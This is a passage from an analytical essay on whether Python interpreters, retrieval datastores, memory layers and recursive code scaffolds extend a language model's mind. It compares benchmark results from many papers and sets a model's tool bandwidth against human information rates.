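The program takes about 60 tokens if the swaps are already in a file, and a computer runs it in a few milliseconds with practically no chance of error. A million swaps take the same 60 tokens, compared with 15 million in prose. If the model has to copy the swaps into the program, 1,000 swaps add perhaps 5,000 tokens, and the number grows with the list.

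Long multiplication shows the same difference. Multiplying two 15-digit numbers by the school method takes 225 one-digit products, plus the additions. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models got over 90% of 3-digit products right without written reasoning, but 5-digit products were too hard even for frontier models. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), frontier models stayed above 50% accuracy up to 8 digits, and every model failed at 15. Written reasoning helps, but *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that models used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. With Python, a model can multiply two 15-digit numbers by writing one line of about 20 tokens.

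### Do tools make new problems solvable?

Language models were handing calculation to programs before today's agents. In 2023, Toolformer learned to insert calls to tools such as a calculator into its text, and program-aided language models wrote code instead of working through the arithmetic themselves. Lin and Xu (2025) argue in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* that tools also enlarge the set of problems a model can solve at all, and they offer two proofs.

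One proof shows that a tool can give a model a realistic chance of producing solutions it would otherwise be very unlikely to produce. The proof uses a hypothetical black box that returns a random string of *m* bits for each input, and always the same string for the same input. A model with access to the box can query it, while a model without access has to guess, with a 1 in 2^*m* chance of being right, or about one in a million for 20 bits.

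The proof is sound, but it concerns access to information more than computation. Nobody could calculate what the box returns, so the box supplies information, as a search engine or a thermometer does. Lin and Xu describe it as an idealised version of functions such as SHA-256, which scrambles data. But SHA-256 is a published algorithm, and a model could work through it without a tool, given enough time.

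Their other proof is closer to what Python does. It compares which methods fit when both models have the same token budget. For many algorithms, writing out the steps in prose takes more tokens as the problem grows, while the program stays the same length. With 128,000 tokens, a model that writes 15 tokens per swap runs out after about 8,500 swaps. A bigger budget raises this limit, but for any finite budget there is still a problem that only the model with Python can finish.

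The argument fails if the token budget is unlimited, because the model could then write out every step. Lin and Xu's claim therefore holds for practical budgets, but for unlimited ones their proofs support it only where a tool supplies information the model lacks. Lin and Xu also count tokens and ignore time. A program that tries every possible 200-bit password takes few tokens to write, but it would never finish running.

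The table's last row assumes numbers that become more precise as the input grows, but a real model's precision is fixed. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that no single model with fixed precision can do arithmetic on expressions of every length, however much it writes. This limit no longer applies if a loop calls the model repeatedly and keeps the intermediate work in an outside memory. The tools in their proof do only simple jobs, such as moving text in and out of the memory.

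*When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for recurrent models, which carry a fixed amount of information from one token to the next. If a tool has a finite memory and a finite set of commands and replies, a somewhat larger model could do the same work without it. But in theory, even a tool as simple as a tape that the model reads or writes one symbol at a time gives it the full power of a computer, provided the tape is unlimited in length.

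Every real computer is finite, so a strict reading would put Python among the tools that add nothing. But to match a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, the larger model would need about 130 billion extra bits, one for each bit of the laptop's memory, so Python still makes an enormous practical difference.

Models can also learn to use such a memory on larger problems than they trained on. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), recurrent models with a search tool handled logic problems with 1,000 linked variables after training on smaller ones.

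### Scores with and without tools

Qiao and colleagues tested their loop on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. In one condition, a model received the whole expression and could reason in writing. In the loop, the model picked the next operation, a tool fetched the two numbers, the model calculated the result, and a tool wrote it back. The tools did no arithmetic. At 30 operations, the loop raised accuracy by 23 points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air. On short expressions it sometimes made no difference or lowered accuracy, because each extra call was another chance to fail. The loop also called the model many times, and Qiao and colleagues did not equalize the amount of computation between the two conditions.

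Lin and Xu tested the small model Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics with and without Python. They let each version try a problem up to 256 times and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was correct.

| Test | Attempts per problem | With Python | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 68.4% | 51.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 1 | 51.3% | 35.9% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 256 | 82.0% | 68.4% |

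AIME, an American school competition, has only 30 problems, so the gap at 256 attempts is three problems. On the other test's 512 hard problems, the gap is 70 problems. Python also added about 9 points at 256 attempts on problems that another model had rated as poorly suited to computation.

Python may not account for the whole gap. The version with Python had extra training that rewarded correct answers, while Lin and Xu describe the text-only version in this comparison only as Qwen3-8B. However, they cite earlier work in which such training improved a text-only model's first attempt but not its best result over hundreds of attempts, so training alone probably doesn't explain the gap at 256 attempts. Both versions had to finish within 16,384 tokens, so the comparison is evidence about what they can do within a practical token budget.

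Developers' headline scores for the strongest current models often don't show how much the models could do without tools. A table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives scores with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions in many subjects: 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, 63.8% for Claude Fable 5, 63.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra. It has no scores for the same models without tools. The table also gives Astra's score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, as 97.6%, but doesn't indicate whether Astra had tools.

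### Deciding what to compute

Using a tool well takes some skill that the tool doesn't have. One problem in Lin and Xu's paper concerns a polygon with *m* sides of one length and *n* sides of another, drawn inside a circle whose radius is the sum of the two lengths. The question is how many pairs (*m*, *n*), with both numbers up to 100, make this possible. The model worked out that a polygon exists whenever a certain equation has a solution:

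m · arcsin(x/2) + n · arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π

The model then wrote a Python program that tested all 10,000 pairs, and read the answer, 940, from the output. The equation and the plan came from the model's weights.

The tool also made up for some missing insight, so the split is less clean than it looks. A mathematician could notice that the equation has a solution exactly when one of the two numbers is at most 5 and the other is at least 7, which gives 2 × 5 × 94 = 940 without a program. With Python, the model didn't need to notice this.

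A model can fail to carry out a plan even when the plan is right. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), reasoning models had to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks between pegs, by listing every move. They failed at about the same number of disks even when the researchers gave them the full method. The shortest solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves, so even at three tokens a move, listing them would exceed the models' 64,000-token limit.

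*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that similar models did very well on the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks when they could write a program that prints the moves. This was a preliminary test with no exact scores, and the program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have remembered it. Still, the result fits the view that their trouble was in carrying out the steps.

A model can also fail to use what a tool returns. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) examined six models with tools for inspecting images. The models often called a tool and then answered without relying on the result, and most of the gain from tools came from a minority of cases. Calling tools more often doesn't necessarily help either. Lin and Xu trained a version of their model to run code earlier and more often. Its average on AIME 2025 rose from 1.3 to 3.3 rounds of code per problem, but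 its accuracy hardly changed.

As a rough approximation, suppose a model succeeds when it chooses the right computation, with probability *d*, and then carries it out correctly, with probability *e*. A perfect tool raises *e* to 1, so

gain = d − de = d(1 − e)

The tool gives the largest gain to a model that plans well but calculates badly. In an invented example, a weak model chooses the right calculation 40% of the time (*d* = 0.4) and carries it out correctly 50% of the time (*e* = 0.5), while a strong model has *d* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.8. They score 20% and 72% without the tool, and 40% and 90% with it. The remaining 50-point gap comes entirely from how well each model chooses what to compute.

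Strong and weak models perform very differently even when both can use a computer. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where models work through a command line, OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at 57.9% and Google's smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash at 19.1%. Either model can run any program it writes, so differences in calculation can't explain much of the gap. Some of it may come from the scaffolds, which OpenAI's table doesn't describe, but a large part probably comes from how well each model's weights enable it to choose commands and interpret their output.

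Python is therefore a good example of a tool in Yudkowsky's sense, like the computers that solve difficult integrals. Giving a model an interpreter raises *e* close to 1 for anything the model can express as a program, so a better interpreter would barely raise it further. Later gains on such problems have to come from *d*.

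## Can an external datastore take the place of a model's parameters?

A model can use Python to multiply two 15-digit numbers, but it can't calculate who wrote *Carmen*. It has to store the fact that Bizet did in its weights (also called parameters) or retrieve it from somewhere else. If a datastore could supply most of what a model knows, much of what looks like the model's mind would be closer to a library, and engineers could extend it without training anything.

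### How weights hold a fact

Each layer of a transformer includes a feed-forward network, which is made up of large grids of weights. Many researchers think this network works like a lookup, as Cheng, Tian and colleagues explain in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026). The first part responds to a pattern in the text, and the second adds information associated with that pattern. Editing methods based on this idea can change a single fact in a trained model, which is evidence for the idea.

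Recall can take several layers. Cheng and colleagues reproduce a case in which a model reads "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first layers, the model's internal state for the last word corresponds to the country Wales. By the fifth layer it corresponds to the title, and at the sixth to Diana.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates that a model can store at most about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes, which by the paper's estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter.

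The 2-bit figure requires each fact to appear about 1,000 times in training, and capacity halves if each appears only 100 times, according to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026). Rare facts therefore take more parameters to store. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) found that capacity grows in proportion to a model's size. It estimated that memorising all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data.

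### Predicting a word with help from neighbours

In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) added a datastore to a trained model without changing its weights. To build the datastore, they ran the model once over a body of text. At every position, they saved the vector (a list of numbers) the model computed from the preceding words and the word that came next.

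To predict a new word, a search program finds the saved vectors closest to the current one, and their next words vote. A neighbour at distance *d* gets a vote in proportion to e^(−*d*), so the closest neighbours dominate. The system then mixes the votes with the model's own prediction:

p = λ · p(neighbours) + (1 − λ) · p(model)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the datastore counts. On their main test, made of Wikipedia text, 0.25 worked best.

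In one of their examples, a passage about a singer's debut in 1909 breaks off at "as Micaela in Bizet's". The next word is "Carmen", to which the model alone gives a probability of 0.167. The datastore contains a sentence about Mahler bringing new operas to a theatre, "including Bizet's", and this neighbour alone gives "Carmen" a vote of 0.356. Another neighbour votes for "opera" with 0.094. Altogether, "Carmen" gets 0.624 of the vote, so with λ at 0.25

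p(Carmen) = 0.25 × 0.624 + 0.75 × 0.167 = 0.281

The probability has risen from 17% to 28%. The formula can also make a prediction worse, because it cuts a correct word's probability by a quarter when no neighbour supports that word.

Khandelwal and colleagues measured the overall effect by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia had a perplexity of 19.59. A model of the same design trained on about 3 billion tokens scored 15.17. Giving the first model those 3 billion tokens as a datastore, without further training, lowered its perplexity to 13.73, so looking the text up worked better than training on it. The model had only 247 million parameters, and a larger one might have learned more from the training.

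They also tried storing the text in a model's weights. They trained a copy of the model until it had memorised its whole training set, then mixed its predictions with the original's. This lowered perplexity by 0.1, while a datastore of the same text lowered it by 1.9. The copy had enough parameters to memorise the text, but it had become worse at handling new sentences.

However, some of the datastore's benefit did not come from stored text. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) recovered 55% of the benefit without retrieval by combining two of the model's own internal representations.

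### RETRO and the trillion-token datastores

Saving a vector for every token takes a lot of space, about 15 terabytes for Wikipedia. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, saved one per chunk of text instead. Their system, RETRO, works in four steps:

1. A program cuts the datastore into chunks of 64 tokens. BERT, an older language model whose weights stay fixed, turns each chunk into a vector that serves as its address.
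2. The program cuts the input into chunks too. For each one, it finds the stored chunks with the nearest addresses and fetches them, along with the 64 tokens that followed each in the original document.
3. A small network encodes the fetched passages as vectors.
4. While the main network predicts the next chunk, about one layer in three reads those vectors through cross-attention, an operation that lets each position in one text draw on another text.

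Khandelwal's system uses its datastore only at the end, when it combines next-word probabilities from the datastore with the model's own. RETRO instead feeds retrieved passages into the model's middle layers, and training adjusts the weights that process them.

RETRO had 7.5 billion parameters and a datastore of 1.75 trillion tokens. Borgeaud and colleagues compared it with Jurassic-1, which had 178 billion parameters, and Gopher, which had 280 billion, on the Pile, a collection of many kinds of text. RETRO predicted the text better than either model on most of the test sets. Borgeaud and colleagues also claimed that RETRO matched GPT-3, but they didn't test GPT-3 on the Pile because Jurassic-1 and Gopher had already beaten it on almost every part.

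Some of the gain came from retrieving text from the test itself. On one Wikipedia test, the full datastore lowered perplexity to an implausibly low 3.92, partly because copies of the test text had slipped through the filter. But retrieval also helped on Wikipedia articles written or heavily edited after Borgeaud and colleagues collected the datastore. On the mathematics part of the Pile, RETRO did no better than a similar network without retrieval.

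On Natural Questions, a test made from real search queries, RETRO scored 45.5%, compared with 30.4% for the network without retrieval. *Atlas* (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) scored over 42% on the same test after training on 64 examples, three points above a model with 540 billion parameters, 50 times as many as Atlas. *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (2024) introduced MassiveDS, an open datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens. Small models that used it could outperform larger models without it on tests of knowledge. They also did better for the same amount of training compute, since indexing a text takes less compute than training on it.

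Since these results were published, developers have learned to get far more out of a small model by training it longer on better text, so a ratio like RETRO's 24 to 1 is not a reliable estimate of how many parameters a datastore would save today.

### How to divide a budget

A fairer comparison would vary the model, its training and its datastore together. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, did this with models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 100 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the results:

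loss = P(N, D) − C · (N/10⁹)^(−δ) · (D/10N)^(−ζ) · log(1 + ηR/10⁹)

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *R* the number of tokens in the datastore. *P* is the loss (a measure of prediction error) without retrieval, and the expression after the minus sign is the reduction in loss from retrieval. A positive δ means that smaller models gain more from a datastore, and a positive ζ means that models trained on fewer tokens gain more. Both were positive on seven of nine tests.

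The logarithm makes returns diminish quickly. With the fitted η of about a million, it is 13.8 for a datastore of 1 billion tokens and 16.8 for one of 20 billion, so twenty times as much text increases the gain by about a fifth. In the measurements, a datastore with one token per parameter typically provided 91% of the largest gain. The fit did not yield a definite η, and the largest datastore was tiny compared with MassiveDS, so the curve may not hold at that scale.

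Singh and colleagues also filled the datastore with text the model had already trained on. In models with at least 728 million parameters, this produced 72% to 92% of the gain that unfamiliar text did. Most of the benefit therefore came from easier access to the model's own training data.

They then asked how many training tokens one datastore token could replace. Retrieval was a poor substitute for training below about five training tokens per parameter, but above that, each datastore token replaced several training tokens. This is only limited support for datastores, because more training adds little to a well-trained model anyway, and the absolute benefit of retrieval had largely levelled off by 3 billion parameters.

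Whether a datastore substitutes for parameters also depends on the measure. The probability assigned to the right answer rose more for small models, but on most of the multiple-choice tests, accuracy rose more for larger and better-trained models. If the goal is correct answers, a datastore works better alongside parameters than in place of them.

None of this includes the cost of searching the datastore and processing a longer prompt for each question. *Context Scaling* (2026) points out that running and storage costs determine how much training a datastore can economically replace.

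### Moving the lookup into the network

Several recent designs divide knowledge between a model's weights and an external store during training. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained models to look up specific facts instead of memorising them, in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* ("Large" was later changed to "Limited"). A program extracted 54.6 million facts from 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and stored them in a database as entries such as (Napoleon, birth date) → 15 August 1769. It also inserted a lookup call into the text before each fact. During training, the model had to predict the call and the rest of the sentence, but the fact didn't count towards the loss, so nothing pushed the weights to store it.

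A model with 382 million parameters that looked up facts in an external datastore wrote biographies in which 31.9% of the claims were correct. The figure was 14.0% for an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text, and 34.0% for Llama 2, which has 7 billion parameters. But lookups made almost no difference (34.6% against 34.5%) on a task of completing short statements where only the first token counted, and Llama 2 scored 44.4%. The datastore's clearest advantage is in editing, because engineers can make the model forget a fact by deleting a row.

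Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) put trained parameters in the datastore instead of text. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, they sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 topics, then kept splitting each topic into 16 until they had 65,536 narrow ones. Topics at each level can have their own block of parameters. When the model trains on a document about chemistry, the program attaches the blocks on that branch to a small main model and adjusts only those blocks and the main model. When someone later asks a question about chemistry, the program attaches the same blocks again.

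A main model of 160 million parameters scored 34.1% on tests of specific knowledge. Adding 18 million parameters from a memory bank of 4.6 billion raised this to 40.3%, close to the 40.9% scored by an ordinary model with 410 million. The gain was greatest for rare facts. A larger main model gave the correct atomic numbers for 17% of the least-mentioned elements, and for 83% when blocks from its memory bank were added. The bank can stay in a phone's flash storage or on an external disk, and the program loads only the blocks it needs.

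Memory layers put the datastore inside the network. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) reported that a 12-layer model with one memory layer beat a 24-layer model and ran twice as fast. In *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024), a layer compares its current vector with several million stored keys, picks the closest few, and mixes their values, giving more weight to those with closer keys. The nearest-neighbour model does almost the same calculation, but its keys and values come from running text through an already trained model, whereas a memory layer's are learned during training.

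Engram, the design in Cheng and colleagues' paper, comes from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It uses a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any input into a table address, to look up the last two or three tokens in a very large table of trained vectors. A gate compares the retrieved vectors with the context and scales them down if they don't fit. Two of the network's 30 layers have such a table.

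For a fair test, Cheng and colleagues kept the total at 26.7 billion parameters and the computation per token constant. They made room for a table of 5.7 billion parameters by removing experts, which are interchangeable parts of a feed-forward layer that the model uses a few at a time. The model with the table scored 60.4% on MMLU, a broad exam, compared with 57.4% for the model without it. The table added 5 points on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, but only 1.9 on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. The researchers explain that the early layers no longer have to assemble names like Diana's. The model's internal state at layer 5 resembled that of the ordinary model at about layer 12, which left more layers for other work.

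They also found that giving the table 20% to 25% of the parameters that are idle for any given token worked best, though it reduced the loss only slightly, from 1.725 to 1.711. DeepSeek has since used a similar share in a much larger model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which Liu and Han used in their scaffold comparison, has 196 billion parameters in Engram tables and 552 billion elsewhere (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) describes similar layers in a Qwen model.

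### Where do the weights end?

The table arranges these designs from an ordinary search tool to an ordinary layer. It also includes REALM, an early system that trained its search component together with the model.

| Design | What the store holds | Where it can sit | Does the lookup run during training? | Does training change the store? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent's file search | Text | Disk | Not necessarily | No |
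| Nearest-neighbour model | Vectors and next words | Search index | No | No |
| RETRO | Text, with vectors as addresses | Database | Yes | No |
| Limited-memory model | Facts | Database | Yes | No |
| REALM | Text, with vectors as addresses | Database | Yes | Only the addresses |
| Hierarchical memories | Trained parameters | Flash storage or disk | Yes | Yes |
| Engram | Trained vectors | Main memory | Yes | Yes |
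| Memory layer | Trained keys and values | Inside the network | Yes | Yes |
| Feed-forward layer | Weights | Inside the network | Yes | Yes |

Moving a table of a model's parameters to another chip shouldn't change whether the table is part of the model's mind or a tool, because the model does the same calculation wherever the table is. Cheng and colleagues moved an Engram table of 100 billion parameters from the graphics processor to the computer's main memory, and the system slowed by at most 2.8%. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposes moving such tables further away, into a pool of memory outside the processors.

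Another possible rule is to count text as a tool and numbers as part of the mind. The nearest-neighbour datastore fits this rule awkwardly, because it consists of vectors that the model computed, but engineers can replace it as easily as a folder of documents.

The best candidate for telling parameters from a datastore is whether training set the stored contents, since that is also what defines a weight. By this test, the hierarchical memories count as parameters and REALM's documents do not. But Pouransari and colleagues can add a new block of memory to a finished model or cut off access to an old one, as people do with documents. And although RETRO's datastore is only text, some of the model's weights exist just to read what the search returns. Borgeaud and colleagues could add those weights to a finished model by training less than 10% of the total and leaving the rest unchanged.

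A gradual series doesn't prove that its two ends are alike. A folder of text takes much less work to change than a feed-forward layer, is easier to inspect, and is less involved in the model's calculations. These properties usually go together in people, but a part of a model can have some without the others, which is a difficulty for Yudkowsky's argument. For example, improving an Engram table or a memory bank changes trained parameters, but it mostly adds knowledge, which humans have long been able to do with books.

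### What a datastore does not replace

Access to more facts doesn't necessarily help a model combine them. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, tested nearest-neighbour models on a wide range of tasks. The models did well where recalling a pattern was enough, but struggled where they had to combine several pieces of information. They still gave wrong answers when the experiment guaranteed that the search found the right entries. Singh and colleagues likewise found that better search queries helped on tests of knowledge but made little difference on other tests.

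Engram shows a similar division inside a single model. When Cheng and colleagues switched the table off, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. The factual scores may exaggerate the loss of knowledge, because the rest of the network had never learned to work without the table. Still, a model can evidently keep most of its reading comprehension after losing most of its facts.

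Searches also fail. If a question requires three facts and each search succeeds 90% of the time, the system finds all three only 73% of the time, before it does any reasoning. Even successful searches can return distracting material. Zhao and colleagues gave a small standard model four Wikipedia articles to read before it wrote each biography, and its factual score rose only from 15.2% to 20.1%. The same kind of search raised its score for completing short statements from 28.4% to 75.8%, so the benefit can depend heavily on the task.

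Training can improve a model's ability to search. *Context Scaling* cites work by Jin and colleagues in which models that had learned to search did 20% to 41% better, in relative terms, than ordinary retrieval systems on factual questions. A datastore therefore takes some facts out of the weights, but the weights must then hold the skill of finding and using those facts.

The model must also choose which to rely on when a fetched passage contradicts its weights. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes earlier studies with widely different results. In one, models kept their original answer 47% of the time when researchers had only swapped a name in the passage. In another, they followed a fluent, coherent false passage 96% of the time. Highly plausible false passages also misled a newer model, GPT-5.2, lowering its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7% on questions it should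 have answered from its weights.

Engineers can't easily fix this by adjusting one part of the network. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that some attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, push the model's answer toward the passage and others push it toward the weights, but heads can switch roles when the conflict between the two sources changes slightly.

Engineers can update a datastore in seconds, but the model may not use the update. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found that the strongest sign that a model would disregard a passage was that the fact was of a kind that changes, which is also the kind most likely to need updating.

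## Is an AI joined to its code and tools more closely than a person is?

A model with an Engram table gets the table's contents as vectors its layers can use directly, while a programmer has to read a computer's results on a screen. A language model that runs code seems to fall somewhere between the two. If its connection to its tools is much closer than the programmer's, Engelbart's mouse may be a misleading comparison. One can measure how close a connection is by how much information passes each second, how long each action takes, how many errors occur, and how much translation the results need.

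### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. One bit is enough to answer a question with two equally likely answers. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second at five characters a word. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. The estimate leaves out how hard the typist strikes each key because that doesn't affect the text.

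Slow fingers don't seem to be what limits people to about 10 bits per second. In blindfolded speedcubing, a contestant studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so studying one means taking in about 65 bits. A record holder did this in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second, before making any moves. Zheng and Meister therefore predict that Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, would send information through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and could use a telephone just as well.

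The figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The rates in Zheng and Meister's own table range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects, with reading at 28–45. *The restless brain*, a review of brain activity, gives an estimate of 100 bits per second or less for conscious awareness. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the finding was airtight for conscious tasks, but that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, notes that the measure also omits the grip, balance and muscle control needed to turn one face of a cube. Jiang adds that nobody has measured whether people have a faster inner stream of plans.

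Sauerbrei's objection matters less here, because people use most tools through deliberate choices. A faster inner stream of thought would matter more, because a better interface might then let people use their tools at that speed.

### Consulting a 300-page manual

Suppose a manual has 300 pages of 300 words, or 90,000 words. At five characters a word and 1 bit a character, it contains 450,000 bits. At Zheng and Meister's reading rates, a person gets through it in 2.8 to 4.5 hours. (That is 340 to 540 words a minute, which is brisk for a technical manual.)

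For a model, the manual is about 120,000 tokens. Speeds vary with the hardware and the number of other users, but a model might read about 5,000 tokens a second and write about 100. Reading is faster because the network can process many input tokens at once but has to produce its output one token at a time.

| Task | Person | Model, at the assumed speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole manual | 2.8 to 4.5 hours | 24 seconds |
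| Copy it out | 12.5 hours | 20 minutes |
| Type a short search and read one page | about 45 seconds | about half a second |

At these speeds, the model writes about 37 times as fast as the typist and reads several hundred times as fast as a person. But these figures count every token, while Zheng and Meister count only what affects the outcome. If the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning to choose among ten options, it takes 20 seconds to produce 3.3 bits, or 0.17 bits per second. A person who thinks for a minute before making the same choice has an even lower rate, so a fair comparison would use the same task for both.

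The advantage also shrinks when the tool is slow. If the search takes *w* seconds, the person needs (45 + *w*)/(0.5 + *w*) times as long as the model. This ratio is 90 when the search is instant, about 5 when it takes ten seconds, and only 1.07 when the tool is a test suite that runs for ten minutes. A coding agent that spends most of its time waiting for tests therefore gains little from its fast connection to them.

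A model can also read a text quickly without using all of it. The OOLONG test requires combining information from almost every line of a long input. Its texts are 131,000 tokens long, slightly longer than the manual. They fit in GPT-5's context window, but the model scored only 44% when it received the text directly.

### From a request to a live session

The loosest connection is a text request to an outside service, made through an ordinary tool call. To have the answer processed further, the model has to copy it into the next request, which takes as long as writing it out and risks mistakes. Even at 99.99% accuracy per token, copying the manual would introduce about 12 errors.

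A live programming session, which programmers call a REPL ("read-eval-print loop"), is closer. As *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) explains, the user enters some code, the computer runs it and shows the output, and the variables remain for the next piece of code. The model can load the manual into a variable named `manual` and then refer to it by that name. When the model writes that one word, the computer moves all 450,000 characters without an error. If in a later call the model loses track of the reasoning behind a calculation, the variable still holds the result.

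Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, go a step further and put the user's own input in such a variable. Their scaffold works like this:

1. It stores the input outside the context window and gives the model only a short description, such as the input's length and opening words.
2. The model writes code to search the input or cut it up. The code can call a language model on any piece.
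3. The scaffold runs the code, keeps the variables, and shows the model only a short part of anything the code prints.
4. The loop ends when the code sets a variable reserved for the answer, which can be longer than the context window.

To find every torque setting in the manual, the model could write:

```
pages = context.split("\f")
jobs = ["List every torque setting here:\n" + p for p in pages]
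found = llm_query_batched(jobs)
```

These three lines start 300 calls, one for each page, and save the replies. The function in the last line comes from a prompt for such a scaffold in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026). That scaffold cuts off printed output at about 20,000 characters, or 13 pages of this manual, so the model has to handle most of the text through code.

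Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested the design with GPT-5, using the cheaper GPT-5-mini for calls on pieces of the input. The table also includes the coding agent OpenCode, with the input saved in a file.

| Test | Input, in tokens | GPT-5 alone | OpenCode with a file | Session, no further model calls | Session with model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about code | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
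| Research in 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 94.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| OOLONG | 131,000 | 44.0 | 52.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 32,000 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

In the first two rows, GPT-5 alone did badly partly because many inputs didn't fit in its context window. An ordinary file solved that problem about as well as the closer connection. On OOLONG, the live session without further model calls did worse than GPT-5 alone. Code can count words but can't determine what a sentence means, so models without those calls fell back on searching for keywords.

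The recursive design has its clearest advantage on OOLONG-Pairs, which requires comparing nearly every pair of entries. Writing out thousands of comparisons is impractical, but a short program can loop through them. But this test has only 20 questions, and the recursive design cost twice as much per question as GPT-5 alone. On OOLONG it cost three times as much, so extra computation may explain part of the gain there.

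A closer connection can also make a model perform worse. On LongCoT-Mini, a set of long reasoning problems, the same kind of scaffold raised GPT-5.2's chess score from 36.6% to 93.0% but lowered its mathematics score from 26.0% to 5.6%. Hints about how to divide the problems raised the mathematics score to 32.0%. Qwen3-Coder, a weaker model, was worse at using the same software. It often made programming errors, and letting each call open a live session of its own lowered its OOLONG score from 48 to 26.

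Training can improve this skill. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples of a larger model working in such sessions, and its scores on the four tests rose by a median of 28%. It also ran more than three times as fast, because it made fewer mistakes. So how closely a model is joined to a tool depends partly on the model's weights.

### Does a close connection make one mind?

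A person on the phone with a colleague hears the colleague's ideas about as fast as people can follow speech, but the colleague is still a separate person. Someone may take half a minute to remember a name, but the memory is still their own. A fast connection is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for something to be part of a mind.

Physical closeness is no better guide to how tightly a person and a tool are joined. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people using a mouse sent 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second to a computer, while those using a brain–computer interface sent less than 0.5.

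It may be more useful to compare the speed of the connection with the speed of thinking. Zheng and Meister found that people perceive and act at similar rates, so a good keyboard slows a typist very little. A model writes both its reasoning and its tool calls one token at a time, so making a tool call doesn't slow it down either. The model uses its tools faster than the typist does, but it also thinks faster, so by this measure it isn't clearly more closely joined to them.

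The measure is less favourable to the model if one looks inside the network. A token chosen from 100,000 possibilities carries at most 17 bits, while the internal state from which the model computes it might consist of 5,000 16-bit numbers, or 80,000 bits. Much of that may be redundant, just as most of what an electrode records carries little information about what a person wants to do. But the model can draw on its internal states for earlier tokens when it writes the next one, while a Python program gets only the text.

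The 300 calls about torque settings have the same limit. People can do only one such task at a time, and Meister told Scientific American that the gap between the brain's capacity and its output would look smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel. A scaffold can run hundreds of model calls at once, but each call processes only its own page and returns a written answer, so together they are more like the staff of a very fast office than a single mind that has read the whole manual.

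A fast connection to a tool can still speed up self-improvement by shortening each round, whether the tool is part of the AI's mind or its environment. If an engineer takes an hour to interpret the results of a ten-minute experiment and a model takes a minute, the round falls from 70 minutes to 11. Further gains in the model's speed then make little difference, because the experiment takes up ten of those 11 minutes.

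### A sense for code

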